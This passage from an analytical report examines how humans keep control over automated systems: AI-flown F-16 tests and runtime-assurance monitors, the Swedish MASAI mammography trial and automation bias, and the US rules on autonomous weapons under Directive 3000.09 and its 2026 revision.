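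Developers turned some of the pilots' objections into further constraints. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, recounts in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, although it has an obvious interest in reporting success.

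Some differences between simulation and war remained in the flight tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. In Sparrow and colleagues' terms, the flights mainly tested how the agents selected an action and revealed much less about perceiving, the stage at which Uber's software first went wrong in Tempe.

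Have Remy, a later project at the Test Pilot School, examined whether its method let agents move from simulation to flight. Its members told Aerospace America that it did. Lockheed Martin, which took part, said that its engineers used lessons from live flights to update the AI and tested the updates within hours (The Aviationist, 2026).

### How runtime assurance works

A safety pilot can stop a learned controller only after noticing that something is wrong. Runtime assurance adds a software monitor that can act sooner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this approach using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014.

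In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the instructor's third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

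The system repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. The primary controller, in this case the pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer.
3. If the recovery path clears the buffer, the proposed command goes through unchanged. If it doesn't, a simple, trusted controller takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
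4. The trusted controller hands back control once the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

In the second step, the monitor checks the escape route instead of the pilot's current course. An aircraft may be well above the ground and already beyond saving, so a state *x* counts as safe only if

*φ*(*t*, *x*) stays within the limits for every *t* ≥ 0

where *φ*(*t*, *x*) is the aircraft's state after *t* seconds of the recovery manoeuvre.

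For an aircraft with its wings already level, diving at angle *θ* and speed *v*, the height it loses in a pull-up at *n* times the force of gravity is roughly

*h* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *θ*) / (*n* − 1)]

if the speed stays constant. At 400 knots, in a 45-degree dive and with a 5 g pull-up, this comes to about 1,000 feet. The pilot can safely keep diving at 3,000 feet above flat ground, but at 900 feet no 5 g recovery will work.

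The primary controller could also be a neural network, because the monitor uses only the aircraft's state and the proposed command. Engineers can therefore rewrite the learned controller without verifying the monitor again, which is useful when they change thousands of lines of code between flights. A monitor can keep a poor controller from flying the aircraft into the ground, but it can't make that controller good at combat. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

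Auto GCAS has more authority than TCAS, which only instructs the crew. Auto GCAS moves the controls itself and informs the pilot, which puts it at roughly level 7 on the ten-step scale. But the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off, so its authority depends on pilots' willingness to leave it on.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose

A monitor with tight limits intervenes early and often. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, leaving them with no protection. The system's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.

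To find out what pilots would count as interference, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 45-degree dive described above, the aircraft falls about 700 feet in that time, so Auto GCAS would have to begin its recovery between roughly 1,700 and 1,000 feet above the ground.

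Looser limits leave less room for errors in the map, the measured speed or the predicted recovery. Pilots can choose between a normal setting and one for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does. Lift doors, for example, should reopen if there is any chance that someone is in the way, because a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds, while a person the system misses may be hurt.

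A learned controller won't switch its monitor off the way an impatient pilot might. Tight limits could still make it lose fights, because an opponent without them can use manoeuvres and airspace that the controller can't.

One alternative to a sudden takeover is to blend the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. It calculates

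command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

where *h* measures how far the aircraft is inside its safe region and is zero at the edge. When *βh* is about 0.7, the pilot and the backup each have half the influence. The engineers choose *β*. A small value brings the monitor in early, and a large one leaves the pilot in charge until much closer to the edge.

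In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but it began to intervene relatively far above the lower limit, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against it. In the g-force tests, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The results are promising, but the lead author runs a company in this field, and the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller. An agent trained for billions of fights might find weaknesses that a test pilot would not think to look for.

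### Hazards the monitor can't sense

A monitor's protection depends on the quality of its information. A faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate checks prevent it from acting when a supporting system has failed. Auto GCAS also relies on stored terrain data, which may not include a recently erected crane.

Avoiding collisions with other aircraft requires another kind of monitor. Singletary and colleagues list this as future work. An Air Force system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine escape manoeuvres, whereas the F-16's ground-collision system has one. In a dogfight, such a monitor would also have to allow two aircraft to fly at each other on purpose.

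Some limits can't be expressed as heights, distances or g-forces. A learned controller could stay within all its height, distance and g-force limits while attacking a friendly aircraft, and a monitor that relied on the same mistaken identification would not detect the error. Patriot's limits on which targets it could engage failed in 2003 for the same reason.

### Fielding the least risky capability first

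Porter and colleagues suggest treating machines like trainee doctors, and give the example of an autonomous multi-role fighter. The Air Force would first test and approve it only for reconnaissance. On those flights and in exercises, the aircraft would record when and how it would have used its other capabilities, such as jamming enemy equipment. If evaluators approved of these "shadow decisions", the aircraft could start jamming, with a person approving each attack.

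The jamming software is already on board, but nobody has authorised its use. This differs from adding each capability when engineers finish it. The aircraft must also be able to record its decisions and the circumstances of each one. Engineers can freeze the software throughout the approval process, but if they change it, they may have to retest tasks they have already approved.

Shadow decisions are good evidence about single choices. If the aircraft would have jammed a hospital's radio, evaluators can see the mistake without anyone carrying it out. Shadow decisions are much weaker evidence about a fight, because each side responds to the other. Suppose the aircraft takes the reconnaissance action *a* in state *s*, but its shadow decision was the attack *b*. Evaluators see the state *s′* that followed *a*, which had probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), but they see no outcome from *P*(*s′*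 | *s*, *b*).

If an aircraft only records the maneuvers it would have made, the records cannot show how a complete dogfight would unfold, however many there are. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft meets an enemy fighter and records that it would have turned hard left to attack, but both aircraft fly straight on. If it had turned, the enemy might have fled, turned inside it or fired. The aircraft's next recorded decision is instead a response to an enemy that was not attacked.

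A supervising doctor has the same difficulty judging a trainee's hypothetical answers, but a patient doesn't adapt to defeat the treatment. Evaluators could simulate the enemy's response, though Porter and colleagues proposed their method for systems that are too hard to simulate convincingly. Live exercises like those of ACE test this better, because a human opponent reacts. A sensible programme would use shadow decisions to catch bad choices of target and mock combat to judge tactics. Shadow records from reconnaissance would be weak evidence for approving an aircraft to dogfight.

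### Uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly in teams with crewed fighters. Fortune (2024) reported plans for more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the regular fleet, with a test pilot still in the cockpit. A kit fitted to the jet automates its flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. A follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use F-16s fitted with the kit to test several agents together and develop them for combat beyond visual range. DARPA expects the results to help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

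Under that division of authority, the pilot of the crewed aircraft would decide what the team should do, and each uncrewed aircraft would decide how to fly to do it. ACE had already studied a version of this, in which an agent handles the dogfight while the pilot attends to the wider battle. To see whether pilots trusted the agent enough to leave the dogfight to it, researchers put sensors in the cockpits of jet trainers and measured the pilots' physical responses. The decision to release a weapon is separate and falls under the US rules on autonomous weapons.

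The pilot's control would depend heavily on the time available. Nobody can approve each turn in a close fight, least of all while flying another aircraft. At longer range there may be time to approve each missile launch, but the pilot may have to rely on how the uncrewed aircraft has detected and labelled the target, much as the captain relied on a single symbol on the warship's screen. An uncrewed aircraft also has no safety pilot aboard, so more depends on the monitor and on a radio link that the enemy may disrupt.

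Front-line units may have to do some of the testing themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates in wartime to arrive within hours or days. He doubts that every update could go back to a central test site, and suggested that each unit might have someone with a special qualification in testing AI. Units that test their own updates in combat will also be under pressure to approve them. The Air Force was far from ready for unit-level testing in 2023, when the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* found that it had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The report also noted that units near the front may lack the data links to send recordings back for retraining.

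Even a well-staffed unit would have trouble arranging a realistic opponent. Air forces normally use their own jets to play the enemy, and human pilots can pretend that an F-35 is a Chinese fighter. Porter and colleagues point out that a learned system may not be able to. If an uncrewed aircraft ignored the F-35, testers could not easily tell whether it had malfunctioned or correctly recognised a friendly aircraft. They propose replacing the perception software's output label, "F-35", with the enemy type. This works only if the software produces a separate label, which a single network running from sensors to controls may not do.

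## AI in breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening programmes invite women for regular X-rays, called mammograms, to find tumours early. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial of almost 106,000 women in south-west Sweden, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested a new way of dividing the reading of mammograms between radiologists and machine-learning software. MASAI tested a whole decision process in ordinary use, including how people responded to the software, whereas the F-16 flights mainly tested what an agent did at the controls.

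### Two readers for every woman

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Each reader either clears the woman or asks to recall her for further tests. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

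That is a small gain for twice the reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and that screening programmes are short of radiologists.

Two readers still miss some tumours. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one, generally have a worse prognosis. Researchers who re-examined the previous mammograms found highly suspicious signs in 20 to 30 per cent of these cases.

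### How the software divided the readers' attention

The software, Transpara version 1.7, gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. They used biopsy results to label more than 10,000 cancers, and included tumours that were visible in earlier images but that radiologists had missed, so the software could learn from some of the radiologists' mistakes.

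In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to switch on only after reading the image without them. Lång and colleagues reported these results for the first 39,996 women in the group:

| Score | Radiologists | Marks | Examinations | Cancers found |
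|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |
| None (software failure) | Two | No | 306 | 0 |

Radiologists still decided which patients to recall, so this arrangement had a human in the loop. But the software decided how many radiologists read each scan, without anyone's approval. That step was at about level 7 on the ten-step scale of automation, because the software assigned the readers and then showed them the score. If it underrated a tumour, only one radiologist had a chance to notice, and the low score gave that radiologist a reason to expect no cancer.

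The loss from removing the second reader is probably small. At a rate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, second readers would find about 23 among 53,000 women. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 10. If the 23 follow that pattern, single reading of examinations with lower scores would miss two or three of them. It would miss more if the software tends to give low scores to the tumours that need a second reader.

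Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to try to make use of the bias that the software introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring images, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer tumours on high-scoring images.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, divided authority differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software couldn't dismiss a case that a radiologist had flagged. This is safer if the software underrates a tumour, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

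### What the trial found

After each woman's X-ray, a computer assigned her at random to AI-supported or standard reading. Neither she nor the person taking the images knew which. The sixteen radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. When they checked after 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1, so they continued.

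*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on interval cancers. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the rates published in the second paper.

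| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings, with only seven more false alarms. Their instructions were to recall women the software placed in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

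The researchers had chosen interval cancers as the main measure before the trial began, because finding more tumours at screening is useful only if it spares women something worse later. They wanted to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, and they set the limit at 20 per cent more interval cancers. The test uses the ratio

*R* = (interval cancer rate with AI) / (interval cancer rate without AI)

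and the new method passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for *R* lies below 1.2. *R* was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. Because the interval also includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours at the start. Some of the difference may be chance, and some may be tumours in the standard group that later screenings will find. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are the usual concern with overdiagnosis. But among invasive cancers,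 the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade.

Overdiagnosis would also make the sensitivity figures look better. Sensitivity here is

(cancers found at screening) / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

and a harmless tumour adds to the cancers found at screening but would never have become an interval cancer. The improvement in sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence of benefit to patients than it looks. The saving in radiologists' work is much more certain.

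### When the suggestion is wrong

MASAI measured the combined result of good and bad advice from the software. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect of bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the system suggested the wrong category for 12.

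RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20 per cent when it was wrong. For radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience, the figures were 82 and 45.5 per cent. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

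This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. No patient depended on the readers' answers in the experiment, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled. Clinics would also be unlikely to buy software that gave bad advice on 30 per cent of cases. Better software would make fewer errors, but radiologists might trust it more and catch a smaller share of them.

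*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI indicated an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times, so experience seems to have protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers. But each group had so few readers that the difference between the two experiments could easily be due to chance.

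In MASAI, Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms don't include tumours that a radiologist misses after a low score makes them less careful. Those mistakes may appear only later, as interval cancers. The final results suggest that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits, but they apply to software that was usually right and was used by mostly experienced radiologists. If a new software version or scanner made the scores less accurate, the experiments suggest that radiologists would correct only some of the errors.

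### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

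The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

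But nobody had randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

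The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although that difference was not statistically significant. In trials elsewhere, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of the loss. A change in the patients would explain both declines. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring. I think loss of skill is plausible but unproven, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials.

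Their study also raises a problem for trials like MASAI. If doctors who use AI get worse at reading mammograms without it, they will perform worse in the comparison group, and AI will look better than it is. MASAI was open to this problem because the same sixteen radiologists read mammograms for both groups. However, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, about the same as the programme had found before the trial, so the detection rate shows no sign that their unaided reading got worse.

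### New scanners and new versions

MASAI tested one version of one product, on images from one manufacturer's scanners, with radiologists at a single centre. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The same score can also mean different things in different places. The developers had calibrated version 1.7 to give about a tenth of examinations each score, but in MASAI only 7.2 per cent scored 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran the same version on Norwegian examinations from different scanners, and 10.1 per cent scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 2026). Under MASAI's rule, the Norwegian programme would have needed second readers for about 40 per cent more women per thousand screened than MASAI did.

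Larsen and colleagues also compared version 1.7 with its successor, 2.1, on the same 117,709 examinations. The newer version was better on average, giving a score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old version. But while the scores of 58 of these cancers rose to 10, the scores of 11 others fell below it. Under MASAI's rule, those 11 women would have lost their second reader because of the update. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the new version was no better at giving these a high score.

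Another full trial would take too long. Version 2.1 was available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the final results for version 1.7. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions on them. These runs will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would have responded to them. Similarly, an aircraft's shadow decisions can't show how an opponent would have reacted.

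The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise such updates in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it sells a device with a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews specified future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer describes each change, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. It also states how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and what risks the change could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without applying again. Any change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, needs a new application.

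This is prior control, applied to software updates. The manufacturer gathers the test data, runs the tests, judges whether the new version has passed and chooses when to release it. The FDA normally doesn't examine the results before the release, so much depends on how the plan defines a pass. Suppose a plan required that at least 87 per cent of known cancers score 10, and that no more than 11 per cent of all examinations do. Version 2.1 would pass on the Norwegian data, with 93.5 and 10.7 per cent, and the 11 cancers that lost their high score would not count against it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had originally seen at least intermediate suspicion of cancer. A stricter plan could require the manufacturer to investigate every cancer whose score fell.

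A plan that tests only the software also can't show how well radiologists will work with it. Hospitals can check this by monitoring recalls and cancers after each update, as Lång and colleagues recommend. Recall rates would reveal some problems within weeks, but an increase in interval cancers could take two years to appear.

### Why a war is harder to randomise

The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women because so few of those screened have cancer. It could recruit them through screening within 20 months, all with the same standard set of images. Armed forces may collect as many satellite pictures or radar tracks, but they have far fewer examples of the events that matter most. For example, Patriot systems engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole of the 2003 war.

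The Swedish researchers could also check who had been right, because biopsies settled most of the suspicious cases and the national health system recorded tumours that appeared later in women whom the radiologists had cleared. Military commanders may lack such evidence. An unknown aircraft may fly away unidentified after a crew holds its fire, and the evidence from a strike may be under rubble in enemy territory. Commanders can then count how often people accepted a machine's recommendations, but not how often those recommendations were correct.

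Unlike a tumour, an enemy adapts to the software, so a result from the first month of a war could be out of date by the third. Researchers could also stop the MASAI trial if screening with AI found too few cancers, but a single mistaken missile launch can kill hundreds of people before anyone has compared two groups.

Armed forces can still randomise exercises. They could randomly assign air defence crews to work with or without a machine-learning classifier on recorded tracks of aircraft whose identities are known. They could also include some wrong labels, as Dratsch and colleagues did. This would show how often crews catch the classifier's mistakes and how many correct warnings they reject. Officers playing the enemy could try to deceive the classifier, though they might not think of the same tricks as a real opponent.

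## The US rules on autonomous weapons and their revision in 2026

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It binds the armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports have often claimed that it does. The directive mostly specifies who must approve such a weapon and what evidence they need.

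### What counts as autonomous

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator once someone has switched it on. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can watch and stop, so the definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop.

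A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the missile. The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank.

Under these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in the other. The classification does not depend on whether a system uses machine learning. Phalanx, which uses fixed criteria, is autonomous in its automatic setting, while a missile guided by a neural network can be semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines, so it does not apply to the naval mine that recognises a type of ship by its sound.

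### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, after assessing the surroundings. The weapon may then operate without a person in the loop.

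This is prior control, which lets the Pentagon apply one standard to very different weapons. A gun that stops missiles at sea leaves no time for the checks that a drone over a town might allow. But the standard is hard to violate, because an official could call almost any arrangement appropriate if somebody thought carefully before launch.

Other clauses are more demanding. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. The people who use it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. This distinction was missing when the Patriot batteries received the "ready" order in 2003.

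### Who approves a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Two officials take part in both approvals.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
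| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
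| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Outsiders can't tell how demanding these reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the earlier directive's review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

Many weapons don't need the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they are for use against equipment and not people. Non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt.

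The exemption for defensive weapons is easy to justify because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But it depends on a weapon's intended use, so it would probably have covered Patriot's automatic mode in 2003, when Patriot mistakenly shot down an F/A-18. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and legal reviews, but they do not get a further review by officials outside the programme.

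Speed has since become more important in the rules for such weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 for weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. This emphasis on speed is reasonable when enemy drones are already attacking bases. But the safety of the limit on repeat reviews depends on how "the same use" is defined, since a weapon that is safe in an empty desert may be dangerous near an airport.

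The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules.

### Two hard cases

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Suppose an officer sends one to attack any air defence radar of a certain type within a square of land ten kilometres across. The officer has approved the area and the type of target, but the munition selects the particular radar. A type of target does not count as a specific group, so the munition is autonomous. It needs both senior reviews because it is also not defending anything.

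Now suppose a reconnaissance drone has shown the officer three missile launchers in a wood, and the officer sends the same munition to destroy them. This use is semi-autonomous, even if the munition selects which launcher to hit. The directive also treats missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

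That condition becomes harder to meet the longer the munition circles. At 40 kilometres per hour, the launchers could travel almost seven kilometres in ten minutes, and other vehicles could take their place. The hardware and software might be identical on both missions, so the classification depends on what the officer knew and how long ago. The munition needs the reviews if the Pentagon intends to use it both ways.

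Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. Suppose a program combines radar data and drone pictures, ranks possible targets and proposes a weapon for each, and an officer approves every strike. If the program is part of a weapon system, the system is semi-autonomous and needs tests but no senior review. Otherwise, the directive does not apply to the program. A program that serves dozens of different weapons could plausibly fall into either category.

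Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for CSIS, a Washington research institute, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly cover software. People still picture a drone or munition, they say, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs these weapons. They would count any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

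Even the broader definition would exclude a program that waits for approval, however brief the approval is. An officer who handles 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each. People can still disagree with a machine under a heavy workload, as the radiologists in MASAI often did. But the time allowed for each decision and the share of proposals that operators reject would be better measures of an officer's control than the label "semi-autonomous", and the directive neither sets a minimum time nor requires a record of rejections.

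### Testing, and testing again after a change

All weapons covered by the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must consider an enemy who adapts and look for unanticipated behaviour.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which doesn't mean never engaging a target. An air defence system that never fired would hit no friendly aircraft, but it would provide no defence. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which happens outside the directive.

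After the first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes these changes using operating states, which are the conditions a system can be in, and a state transition matrix, which records how the system can move between them. A simplified Patriot might have the states "standby", "ready" and "firing", and switching to automatic mode would let it go from "ready" to "firing" without an operator. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require retesting the whole system.

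This approach suits software whose modes an engineer has written down. Retraining a classifier can change which aircraft the system labels as hostile without changing any state or transition. The general duty to test changes covers retraining, but testers have to decide how much testing is appropriate.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Whether a change requires a new review therefore depends heavily on how precisely the reviewers defined what they were approving. Unlike the FDA's change control plans, the directive doesn't require anyone to state in advance what results a new version must achieve.

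It does require that engineers can reprogram AI quickly with new data. This may save lives in a war, because an enemy will change its decoys, but each quick update leaves less time for the tests that are supposed to follow it.

### Memorandum 11 and the missing revision

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove unnecessary obstacles to doing so. It also requires that their AI systems be reliable and controllable, and gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. The defence secretary must issue an updated version of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, within 90 days and review it every year.

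The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no revision of the 2023 directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wants. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it never mentions human judgment. A drone that follows an order to attack every vehicle in a district respects the chain of command, but a reviewer could still object that the order leaves too little to human judgment. That objection would be harder to make if the revised directive replaced its phrase about human judgment with the memorandum's wording. However, the memorandum does not order this change, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which implies some continuing human role.

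Bondar and Mande welcomed the annual review because AI changes so quickly. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

Congress may also intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has drafted its own rules, while the House version of the same defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave the department more freedom. The Senate draft, whose passage was uncertain, would also have the Pentagon study whether soldiers who use AI lose essential skills, the concern that the Polish researchers raised about colonoscopy.

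### An unpublished targeting doctrine

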